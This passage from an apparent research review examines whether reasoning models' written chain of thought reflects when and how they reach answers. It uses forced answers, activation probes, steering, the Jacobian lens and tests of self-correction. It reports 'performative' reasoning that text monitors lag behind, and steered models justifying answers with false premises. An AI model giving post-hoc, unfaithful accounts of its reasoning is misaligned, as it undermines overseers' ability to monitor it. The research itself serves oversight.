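Forecasting appears to be another task where a model often keeps its first answer. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model's answer with no reasoning matched its usual answer on 67 per cent of test questions, and reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on questions like those it was trained on. A study that kept only traces with a large gain from reasoning would miss many questions where the first answer didn't change.

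### Other rules give other settling points

Datta and colleagues define settling by the last change of answer and ignore confidence. This avoids the mistake with 67, but it makes the result sensitive to brief flips, in which the answer changes for up to three sentences and then changes back. The models in their study averaged between one and six of these flips per trace on multiple-choice and numeric questions. To filter them out, the researchers accept a new answer only after it has held for several sentences in a row.

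A flip can occur at step 7 of the divisibility trace. If the investigator cuts the trace after the subtotal of 48, the model may answer 48 even though it is not uncertain about 51. The last change of answer would then come at the very end of the trace. If a new answer had to hold for two cuts in a row, the settling point would be step 6.

*Drop the Act* (2026) uses the first correct forced answer, which here would be at step 5, and labels every later step performative. It presents this as a measure only of timing, not of whether the steps support the answer or caused it. Even for timing, the measure has a drawback, because a model can reach a right answer and then switch to a wrong one. Caldarella and colleagues looked for such switches, mainly in models that reason about images as well as text. In 11 per cent of multiple-choice questions and 24 per cent of free-form ones, the model gave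 the right answer at some cut but finished with a wrong one.

Zhou and colleagues found this much less often, in 3.4 per cent of mathematics traces from a small text-only model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The two studies differ in their models, their tasks and where they cut the traces. Caldarella and colleagues cut at every line break, which gives a model more chances to hit the right answer by luck. They argue that luck isn't the explanation, because lucky hits should be more common on multiple-choice questions than on free-form ones. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that the model had settled on the right answer when it first gave it.

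Some traces may have no useful settling point. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, classifies a trace as "noisy" if its forced answers switch between right and wrong at least ten times.

Cutting a trace short can also make a model look less settled than it is. Dalton forced answers from two versions of Olmo-3 on 100 addition problems with two or four digits. The final version was right 98 per cent of the time with no reasoning, 17 per cent when cut off two-thirds of the way through its own trace, and 95 per cent at the end. The model had probably not lost the ability to add. Dalton suggests that a cut in the middle of a calculation leaves a partial result or an unfinished check as the most recent text, which draws the model towards an intermediate number.

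On four- and six-digit problems, Dalton counted an answer as settled only if it was right at that cut and at every later one. Halfway through the trace, the answer had settled in at most 18.8 per cent of traces for any pairing of the model that wrote the trace with the model that answered. Gemma-4, by contrast, often settled in the first quarter. The difference is partly due to Dalton's rule, since one wrong answer at a late cut undoes an early settling point. It is also partly due to the sample, because Scalena and colleagues would have excluded problems that the model could already solve without reasoning.

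### The test with corrupted numbers

Truncation shows that the text up to the boundary is enough to produce the final answer. To test whether the text after it matters, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in AIME 2025 traces from gpt-oss-20b, raising or lowering them by 1 to 5, and then forced an answer. When they changed 20 per cent of the numbers before the boundary, the model still gave its original answer in 61 per cent of runs, compared with 95 per cent when they changed the same share after it. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 27 and 72 per cent.

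They conclude that the later text is "epiphenomenal", meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it. The percentages aren't fully comparable, because the two tests also differ in how much intact text the model is given.

| Text before the boundary | Text after the boundary | Original answer survives (20% of numbers changed) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Removed | 100% of the traces kept for the test |
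| Numbers changed | Removed | 61% |
| Intact | Numbers changed | 95% |
| Numbers changed | Intact | Not reported |

The model can still use the whole original derivation when the later numbers are wrong, but when the earlier numbers are wrong, the only correct text it has is the question. Some of the gap between 61 and 95 per cent may therefore come from the missing text and not from any special importance of the early steps.

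A fairer test would use the missing combination, a corrupted derivation followed by intact checks. If the model recovered the original answer, the checks would clearly be able to influence it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) do something similar for single steps in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, the source of the number-changing method. They test each step with its earlier context intact and again with that context corrupted. In one example, a model follows a correct self-check after corrupted text and recovers the right answer, but in another the model ignores the check and answers wrongly.

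The existing results also show that the later text can affect the model's answer, at least when that text is badly wrong. Changing half of its numbers changed 28 per cent of answers, even though everything before the boundary was intact. Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the later text is useless, because they measured only its effect on a forced answer. It might also help the model judge its confidence or handle a follow-up question.

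### Why a stable answer says little about later checks

One finds a settling point by looking back from the end of a trace. If a check at step 7 had overturned the answer 51, a last-change rule would have placed the settling point at step 7. Under that rule, by definition, no step after the settling point changes the answer. The confidence-based boundary doesn't guarantee this, so the stability that Scalena and colleagues observed is an empirical finding. But it describes only what happened in those traces, most of which probably ended in a right answer that even a sound check would have left unchanged.

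Judging whether an answer has settled is harder while the trace is still being generated. *VERS* (2026) treats an answer as settled once four forced answers in a row agree, which happened after a median of about 540 thinking tokens. Returning that answer lowered accuracy by 13.7 percentage points compared with letting the model continue. Ending the thinking at the same point but letting the model write a normal answer lowered accuracy by only 3.9 points, which suggests that a bare forced answer understates what the model can do with the same trace. Where the settled answer was wrong, ending the thinking there lowered accuracy by 7.1 points, so later thinking had evidently been correcting some of those answers.

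*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) separates two kinds of wrong answer at an early stop. Some are still wrong at the end of the full trace, and others are premature, meaning the model would have corrected them if it had continued. A forced answer alone doesn't show which kind it is, so the investigator has to let the trace run.

Zhou and colleagues express the difference as two probabilities at the same point t: π_t, that an answer forced now is correct, and Φ_t, that the answer will be correct if the model reasons to the end. Stopping helps only if π_t is larger than Φ_t. If two traces each have a 50 per cent chance of ending correctly, but an answer forced now would be correct 75 per cent of the time for one and 25 per cent for the other, stopping helps the first and harms the second. Forcing answers at t gives an estimate of π_t, and sampling new continuations from t gives an estimate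 of Φ_t.

They took 379 points at which their 1.5-billion-parameter model held a right answer and continued the reasoning four times from each. All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the points, and accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. At 90 of the points, they then inserted a one-sentence claim that a recheck had produced a different, wrong answer. When they forced an answer immediately afterwards, it was right in 32.2 per cent of cases, but when they let the model continue, its final answer was right in 93.6 per cent. At those points, the forced answer was a poor guide to the final one. The result doesn't identify which later sentences corrected the error. Testing whether a particular passage of self-critique can do so requires planting an error before it.

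## Look inside the model for an answer it has not yet written

Forced answering interrupts the model, which can distort the result. For example, halfway through a calculation, Olmo-3 seemed to lose the ability to add. An activation probe instead reads the model's internal states without disturbing the trace. It requires access to those states, so outsiders can use it only on open-weight models.

### Training a probe and running it along a trace

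Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, at every token. A probe takes these numbers and gives a probability for each possible answer. An investigator can build a probe in five steps.

1. Run the model on several thousand questions that share a fixed set of answers, such as A to D. Save the activations and record each final answer.
2. Label the activations from each trace with the answer the model eventually gave, right or wrong.
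3. Adjust the probe's weights until its predictions fit the labels. The model's own weights stay the same.
4. Test the probe on new questions. Train a second probe on random labels, which should do no better than chance.
5. Apply the probe to a new trace up to step 1, then up to step 2, and so on, and plot the probability of each answer.

This method requires a fixed set of answers, which limits what one can study. To apply it to the divisibility question, an investigator would have to offer options, such as 33, 51, 67 and 83, and the model might then reason differently.

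The simplest probe is linear. It computes softmax(Wh + b), where h holds the activations at one token, W and b are learned weights, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. When Boppana and colleagues tested linear probes on DeepSeek-R1, the best one predicted the final answer only 31.85 per cent of the time, averaged over positions in the trace, compared with about 28 per cent by chance. They attribute this to the answer being readable at some tokens but not others, so a probe that reads a single token usually misses it.

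They therefore used an attention probe, which reads all the tokens so far and learns which ones to weight. In its basic form, it works like this:

a_i = exp(q · h_i) / Σ_j exp(q · h_j)

z = Σ_i a_i h_i

prediction = softmax(Wz + b)

The learned vector q gives high scores to tokens that carry information about the answer, and z is the weighted average of their activations. The researchers trained the probe on the beginnings of traces, cut at random lengths, so that it would work at any point in a trace. It reached 87.98 per cent, against 28.24 per cent for a probe trained on random labels. These figures are for the layer that did best on the test questions, which inflates them slightly but can't explain a gap that large.

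### A probe, a forced answer and a reader compared

Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting the final answer of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from part of a trace: the attention probe, forced answering, and a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that saw only the text. The monitor had to name the answer the model was heading for, or reply "N/A" if the text didn't show one. They used 528 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 157 from GPQA-Diamond, which is harder.

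On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, and the monitor matched their accuracy only later. The best probes did better than chance while R1 was still processing the question. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together.

One MMLU-Redux question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability above 90 per cent from the start. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, while the probability stayed the same. The researchers suggest that training for correct answers encourages relevant, mostly true text, because it helps the model reach them, but does little to encourage brevity or stating the answer early.

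To measure the mismatch, they fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the trace and compared the curves' slopes in each 5 per cent segment. Their performativity score is the average difference in slope. A score near zero means the text becomes more informative about as fast as the internal prediction improves.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
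|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is clear for R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS, whose score on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions is still more than half its MMLU-Redux score. The description of GPQA-Diamond traces as "genuine" reasoning therefore fits GPT-OSS less well.

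Because the score compares slopes, it can miss a constant gap between the probe and the monitor. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80 to 95 per cent over a trace and the monitor's from 10 to 95. The slopes are 0.15 and 0.85, and the score is 0.70. If the probe instead stayed 30 points ahead, the score would be zero, even though the text lagged behind the model at every step. The curves for R1 on GPQA-Diamond start close together, so its low score isn't hiding a gap of this kind.

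Part of the gap between the probe and the monitor comes from how the two were set up. The monitor's instructions favoured "N/A" over an early guess, whereas the probe always picks a letter and is sometimes right by luck. The monitor also has nothing to read at the start of a trace. These differences apply to both easy and hard questions, so they don't explain the difference between the two sets. But because of them, one can't read 0.417 as the share of the reasoning that is performative.

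The probes might also have looked slow on the harder GPQA-Diamond because the researchers trained them only on MMLU-Redux. Their average accuracy there was 67.77 per cent for R1 and 50.74 per cent for GPT-OSS. Further training on 19 GPQA-Diamond questions made almost no difference, and forced answering, which involves no training, gave a similar pattern. Poor transfer therefore seems an unlikely explanation for R1. It may explain part of the result for GPT-OSS, whose forced answers were right more often than the probe when the two disagreed.

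### Smaller models take longer

Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux comparison on four smaller models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) trained to imitate R1. Probes generally found the answer earlier in larger models. Probe accuracy was high almost from the start of the trace for the 671-billion-parameter R1, while for the smallest model it began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half. The gap between probe and monitor in the first half was also smaller for the smaller models. The researchers conclude that a small model may need to reason through a question that a large one can answer from memory.

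That is plausible, but size isn't the only difference between R1 and its imitators, which started from another family of models. The results for the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters were also similar, and probes failed at many layers of the two larger ones, perhaps because their training was unstable.

A probe has the clearest advantage over forced answering in these smaller models. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace, possibly because an interrupted model relies on whatever it is computing at that moment. For R1, forced answering did at least as well as the probe early in the trace.

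### When a change of mind is real

If all deliberation were performative, models would express doubt as often in confident traces as in uncertain ones. Boppana and colleagues tested this by having the monitor mark inflections, which are steps where the model backtracks, has a sudden realisation or reconsiders. They classed a trace as consistently confident if the probe's confidence in the final answer started at 90 per cent or more and never fell below that. On MMLU-Redux, the 215 of 522 R1 traces that met this standard had 0.020 inflections per step, against 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096.

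In a trace of 100 steps, that is 2 inflections against 4.5 for R1. The difference suggests that visible doubt often accompanies real uncertainty, but it falls well short of the claim in the paper's abstract that inflections occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The less confident group also includes traces in which confidence dipped slightly below 90 per cent without any large shift. Harder questions could also produce both more doubt in the text and lower confidence in the probe, without any particular "wait" marking a change of answer.

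The researchers also checked whether inflections came within ten steps of a jump in the probe's output, defined as a change of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading answer from one step to the next. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a jump as in windows without one, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. Jumps were not noticeably more common after inflections on either set. For GPT-OSS, there were some signs that the text changed first. The results for both models depended heavily on the window and the threshold. A "wait" is therefore some evidence of how sure the model is on a question, but weak evidence of when its favoured answer changed.

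Individual traces can still be convincing evidence of a revision. On a question about the output of a print statement in Python 3, the probe at first predicted an answer that fits the older Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90 per cent. At step 38 the trace began to discuss the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

The researchers also used the probe to decide when R1 could stop reasoning. Stopping at 95 per cent confidence on MMLU-Redux kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy and saved 68 per cent of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80 per cent confidence also kept 97 per cent of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. So traces on hard questions also continue long after the answer becomes readable, even if the answer takes longer to appear. The small loss of accuracy shows that the probe's early answer is sometimes worse than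 the model's final one.

### Predicting success without knowing the answer

A probe's labels determine what it detects. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics problem, not what its answer would be. After only four tokens of reasoning, the probes reached an AUC of 0.84. The AUC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen solved problem higher than a randomly chosen unsolved one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

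Much of this result could come from recognising hard problems. Half of David's 1,500 problems were easy and half were hard, and Qwen3-8B solved 85.1 per cent of the easy ones and 32.1 per cent of the hard ones. Predicting success on every easy problem and failure on every hard one would be right 76.5 per cent of the time, with an AUC of about 0.77. The probe was right 76 per cent of the time after four tokens. Its AUC was 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, so it did pick up something beyond the two difficulty labels. That might include the likely length of the response, because David capped responses at 512 tokens, 566 of them reached the cap, and unfinished answers presumably counted as wrong.

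David interprets the early signal as the model's assessment of its own progress. The signal could equally reflect how familiar the problem type is. In the divisibility example, such a probe might predict success after the first few words, when a forced answer would still be 33. It therefore can't show when the model settled on 51.

### Changing the answer from inside

Researchers can test whether a model uses the answer that a probe reads from its activations by altering those activations and checking whether the model's answer changes to match. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* with five instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Such models can reason step by step when asked but have no special training in reasoning at length. The four yes-or-no tasks were spotting anachronisms, making simple logical deductions, judging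 social behaviour and deciding whether sentences about sport are plausible.

The researchers read the activations at the last token before the reasoning began. They averaged them over questions where the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

w = μ_yes - μ_no

They predicted the answer to a new question by measuring how closely the model's activations pointed in the direction w. This simple linear method worked, unlike the linear probes on R1, probably because it always used activations from the same token. The AUC was above 0.98 for every model on anachronisms and social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 on sport, and 0.69 to 0.88 on logic.

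They then steered the models by adding a multiple of w to the activations at every token written after the prompt:

h' = h + αw

A positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". Any large disturbance might change an answer, so for comparison they also added random vectors of the same length at right angles to w. Steering along w flipped more answers than the random vectors did in every model and task. The random vectors still flipped many, up to about half, as you would expect on a yes-or-no question if the model were guessing.

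The text often changed along with the answer. In one case, a steered model supported its new answer with the false statement that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, the model stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them, which Cox and colleagues take as evidence that the answer had bypassed the written reasoning. In a random sample of 200 responses whose answers had flipped, a judge model found 47 with false premises that supported the answer, 40 with true premises that didn't, and 108 with false premises that didn't support it either. Steering therefore often seems to have damaged the reasoning generally.

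Some of the flips also have a simpler explanation. The steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have pushed the model directly towards the word "yes" or "no". The researchers acknowledge this and don't claim to have edited an earlier decision. Steering the model only during its reasoning would separate the two possibilities.

They conclude that the answer usually forms before the reasoning, but that the reasoning can still override it. They tested the first claim directly by replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis and checking whether the answer stayed the same. They tested the second by replacing the reasoning with an altered version that implied the opposite answer. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, with answer changes measured on 50 correctly answered questions per task.

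| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning | Answer changed: ellipsis | Answer changed: opposite reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Logic | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |
| Social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |

On anachronisms, the probe could predict each of the five models' answers almost perfectly and the models hardly needed their reasoning, yet misleading reasoning changed 52 to 78 per cent of the answers. Cox and colleagues call the early answer "pre-committed", but it is more like a strong first preference, since it can still change.

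The sport results show why a good probe shouldn't replace a forced answer. Gemma 2 9B's answers were highly predictable before it reasoned, but half of them changed when an ellipsis replaced the reasoning. Some of this is probably a reaction to the odd prompt, since the model did much better when simply asked for an answer. The reverse happened on logic, where the probe for Qwen 2.5 3B reached only 0.69, yet none of the model's 50 answers changed with the ellipsis. The model may have worked out the answer in the few tokens after the probed position.

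The researchers also tested one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. On anachronisms, the AUC was again above 0.9, but steering had a negligible effect on the answers. The researchers suggest that models trained to reason at length depend more on what they write. The steering method could also be at fault, as with Dalton's attempts to swap carried digits, so this result doesn't rule out that the early information affects the answers.

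### Reading a word and then swapping it

A newer method combines the reading and the alteration without training a probe on answers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published with Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), introduces the Jacobian lens. For every token in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the activations that tends to make the model produce that token, now or later. It does so by averaging, over 1,000 prompts, how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final layer at the same or a later position:

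J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

An investigator can get a ranked list of words from a set of activations by applying J_ℓ and then the model's normal output step. The investigator can then swap two of the words inside the model and see whether its answer changes. Without this test, the words might only track the model's computation without affecting it, which Anthropic compares to a scoreboard tracking a game.

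For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that, on 50 questions with a similar unspoken step, this kind of swap produced the matching new answer in 54 per cent of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

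Another experiment shows that a model can have readable information it doesn't use for the task at hand. The researchers gave a model passages in various languages and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the text, or say whether the language changed partway through. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model name French, and answer Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. This pattern held across eight passages.

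A blank reading from the lens isn't conclusive either. When the model continued a passage whose lines were of regular length, it broke its own lines at about the right place, although no character count appeared in the lens. When asked for the count, the model gave it, and numbers appeared in the lens.

This adds a usable test for stated reasoning. In the divisibility example, an investigator could look for 51 and 67 after step 2, swap them, and let the model continue. If the answer changed to match the swap, the model was using that information. Numbers are an awkward choice, though, because the basic lens covers only single tokens and some models split 51 into two. In a test that swapped countries, months, animals and number words across 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps worked at normal strength. Number words did poorly and country names worked best, so a question with a country as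 its answer would be a better first test.

Anthropic has released code and a demonstration for open-weight models, and the blog post *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on one. The swaps described here used short prompts. Anyone applying them to a long trace should first test them on cases where forced answering has already shown the favoured answer.

### Whether reasoning is mainly internal

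In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers should look for a model's reasoning primarily in its internal states and treat the text as a partial view of it. Wang presents this as a default working hypothesis that some tasks will contradict, which is a weaker claim than the title makes. Wang also treats probe results as evidence about prediction and timing, and as evidence of cause only when an intervention supports them.

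There are two main rival views of why written reasoning helps a model. One is that the model benefits from the content of the steps it writes. The other is that it benefits mainly from the extra computation it performs while writing, whatever it writes. In support of the second view, Wang cites experiments in which meaningless filler tokens preserved much of the benefit of written reasoning on some tasks.

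Wang compared interventions on the text, on internal states and on the amount of computation, using equal resources for each. Internal interventions did best on grade-school mathematics, by 1.9 percentage points. Changes to the text did best, by 2.3 points, on questions that required combining several documents, where the set-up made success depend on a written search plan. Extra computation did best on harder mathematics, by 3.4 points, and no type of intervention was clearly best on programming. The margins are small, but each of the three clear results held for all three models tested.

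On harder tasks, models don't seem to have a finished answer before they start to write. R1's answers to GPQA-Diamond questions became readable from its internal activations at about the same rate as its text revealed them. Cox and colleagues' probes were weakest on logic, where written reasoning generally helped most.

This doesn't settle which rival view is right. In the divisibility trace, the model might need the written figures of 50, 33 and 16 to reach 51, or it might need only the extra computation that comes with writing them. A probe would show the answer emerging gradually alongside the text in both cases. Telling them apart requires changing what the model has written while keeping the amount of computation the same.

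## Test whether self-critique can change the answer

In steps 6 and 7 of the divisibility trace, the model rechecks 51 and keeps it. Whether those checks could have changed the answer depends on what the model would have done if 51 had been wrong. Counting how often answers change gives a rough idea of this, but planting an error just before a check and seeing whether the model corrects it gives a better one.

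### Reviews with and without help

A check inside a trace, like step 6, is part of the same generated text as the answer it examines. A user or a program can also send a finished answer back to the model for review. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if the request contains no new information. Alternatively, the model can review its answer using outside feedback, such as the result of a software test.

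Outside feedback makes self-correction much easier. A failed test shows the model that something is wrong, and often roughly where, so the model only has to repair it. Without the test, the model must also find the error, so success with feedback is weak evidence that a model can check itself. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) describes a case in between, in which small models receive the correct answer and look for flaws in their own earlier reasoning. A model that can't find the flaw with this help is unlikely to find it alone.

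### The dispute over self-correction

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues reported that models could improve their output by criticising and rewriting it over several passes, a method they called Self-Refine. The same year, Huang and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models without outside feedback often failed to improve on reasoning tasks and sometimes became less accurate. Both results can be true, since they concern different tasks and kinds of feedback. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) makes this argument about self-correction without outside feedback, predicting that its effect will vary from task to task.

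The 2023 finding still holds for many newer models. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 open-weight models, some trained for reasoning, to review their finished answers. Always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (inferring causes from correlations). In other cases the gains could be large, such as 27.6 percentage points for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on Corr2Cause.

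The wording of the request matters too. Zhang tried five wordings on BoolQ with 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it least. Wordings that pushed the models harder to switch answers increased the number of correct answers made wrong more than the number of wrong answers corrected. A request for a review can evidently hint that the answer is wrong, which is one reason not to apply these results to checks that a model starts itself.

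### Counting what happens to the answers

Anyone with a set of traces and the correct answers can count what self-critique does to them.

1. List the candidate answers in each trace in order.
2. Mark each one right or wrong.
3. Classify each change from one candidate to the next. A right answer can stay or become wrong. A wrong answer can stay, become right, or give way to a different wrong answer.
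4. Classify the change from the first candidate to the last in the same way, which gives one result per trace.

Steps 3 and 4 can give different impressions. The candidates in the divisibility trace are 67, 51, 51 and 51, because both checks give 51 again. Two of the three transitions are confirmatory, but the trace as a whole corrects a mistake.

Here are the results of step 4 for 100 constructed traces.

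| First answer | What happens to it | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stays | 69 |
| Right | Becomes wrong | 1 |
| Wrong | Becomes right | 4 |
| Wrong | Becomes a different wrong answer | 2 |
| Wrong | Stays | 24 |

Accuracy rises from 70 to 73 per cent because the model corrects four wrong answers and changes one right answer to a wrong one. Of the 93 answers it leaves unchanged, 69 were already right, and even a perfect checker would have kept them. The large number of unchanged answers therefore doesn't show that the self-critique has no effect.

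The 30 wrong answers are more informative. The model kept 24 of them, or 80 per cent, so its critique usually failed where it was needed. The critique wasn't necessarily empty, because the model may have noticed a problem it couldn't solve. The four corrections don't show that the critique worked either, since a fresh attempt at the same problems might have fixed as many. With only 30 wrong answers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share corrected runs from about 4 to 31 per cent.

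Zhang summarises such counts in two rates. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that become right, here 4 out of 30 (13.3 per cent). The harm rate is the share of right answers that become wrong, here 1 out of 70 (1.4 per cent). If a is the accuracy of the first answers, then

change in accuracy = (1 - a) × recovery rate - a × harm rate

which gives 0.30 × 0.133 - 0.70 × 0.014 = 0.03, the three points above. The formula explains why the same skill at correcting errors can help one model and not another, as three of Zhang's results illustrate.

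| Model and questions | First answers right | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | -1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it still lost accuracy because it had far more right answers to begin with.

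The 17.4 per cent in the first row is low for grade-school problems. At least one other model in the study was limited to 256 tokens for its answer. If Llama-3.1-8B had a similar limit, the second pass may often have finished a cut-off answer instead of correcting a wrong one.

An unchanged answer can also come from the software around the model. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K before the review and the same 533 after it. The model explicitly kept its answer in 869 of the 1,319 cases, but in 432 others the software kept the answer by default, so those cases can't be used to assess the model's judgement.

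### What the text after the first answer achieves

Kang and colleagues applied the counting method to checks inside traces. They tested eight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b, Magistral-Small and DeepSeek-R1-0528. Each model produced 3,427 traces on problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, Olympiad Bench and MATH-500. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, found the candidate answers in the traces.

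Over 90 per cent of transitions were confirmatory. In most cases, fewer than 2 per cent of all transitions turned a wrong answer into a right one. These figures count transitions, so a trace that corrects its answer once and then confirms it five times adds one correction and five confirmations.

Comparing first and last answers avoids this problem. Averaged over the five datasets, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points after the first candidate answer, depending on the model, while the text after that candidate took up 16.8 to 47.8 per cent of the tokens. Kang and colleagues conclude that the first attempt matters most. Most of the accuracy does come from that attempt, but the formula above shows that a model whose first answers are mostly right can't gain much, however good its checks are. The table below therefore compares the gain with the number of wrong first answers for Qwen3-8B,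 the model with the largest average gain.

| Dataset | First answer right | Final answer right | Net reduction in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |

On MATH-500, the easiest set, wrong answers fell by two-thirds, although accuracy rose by only about five points. On AIME 2024, the later text made almost no difference.

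Some of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 may be due to errors in extracting candidate answers. Human annotators accepted 94 per cent of the 426 extracted candidates they reviewed. If the extractor mistakes an intermediate number for an answer, a trace that was right all along will look as if it corrected a wrong answer. Only 7.8 per cent of the first candidates on MATH-500 were wrong, so even a few such mistakes would account for much of the gain.

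Kang and colleagues also tried removing the later text. They trained a small model to detect the first candidate answer and ended Qwen3-8B's thinking there. Average accuracy fell from 84.7 to 80.9 per cent, and the model used 29.9 per cent fewer tokens. The loss is close to the 3.5 points that Qwen3-8B had gained after its first candidate, so the later text seems to correct some answers. Part of the loss could come from the detector stopping the model too soon.

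The models seem to check their answers more where checking is less needed, since they produced more candidate answers on easy problems than on hard ones. On MATH-500, Magistral-Small used an average of 3,547 tokens to reach its first candidate answer and another 5,936 after it.

In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied self-affirmation reflections, which they define as redundant passages that affirm what the model has already written, usually after a correct step. A language model labelled these passages and agreed with human labels 80.6 per cent of the time on a small test set. The first word of such a passage, often "Wait", tended to have a lower probability than the first word of other reflections. The model's probability was often split between starting another check and moving on.

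They used this pattern to remove many of the passages by setting the probability of "Wait" or "wait" to zero whenever it fell below a threshold. With the threshold they chose for each of five models, the output became 8.4 to 18.7 per cent shorter, and average accuracy changed by between -0.7 and +0.7 points. Many of these checks therefore contributed little. But the thresholds were high, at 0.7 or 0.9, so the method must have blocked some other reflections, and the model could still begin a check with a different word. Accuracy also varied by a point or two between thresholds without a clear pattern, so the experiment could easily miss a small loss.

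The definition also limits what the study can show about self-critique. A passage counts as self-affirming because it affirmed the earlier text, but the same kind of check might have caught a mistake if there had been one.

### Second attempts that repeat a failure

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, to supply new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of trick questions whose obvious answer is wrong. This task is more open than the problems so far, which have a single right answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. People tend to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

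In each session, each model supplied four questions, which it either invented or found among existing trick questions outside the test. Three judge models rejected questions that copied the test, lacked an obvious wrong answer, were unclear or needed too much mathematics. Of the 256 questions, 59 passed. For each rejected question, the model explained the failure, wrote itself advice and tried again.

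The paper's best-known result is that 85.36 per cent of the reflection attempts that failed (484 of 567) repeated the original category of failure. This figure excludes the attempts that succeeded. If all 197 rejected questions went through the study's four kinds of second attempt, there were 788 attempts in total, and about 61 per cent of them repeated the failure. The average pass rate rose from 23.0 to 44.1 per cent.

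Some repetition would occur by chance, because a few categories account for most failures. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that random draws from the same mix of failures would match the original category 74.69 per cent of the time. The observed rate of 85 per cent is only about 11 percentage points higher, though this is still clear evidence of persistent errors. The labels are also imperfect, since human raters and the judge models agreed only moderately.

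A comparison with plain retries is stronger evidence against the idea that reflection worked. In one of the four kinds of second attempt, the model replaced the failed questions without using any advice. This did about as well as two of the three methods that used the model's own advice. The third, in which the model used its explanation of the failure, did better on average, but the difference was not significant for six of the eight models. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from having another try.

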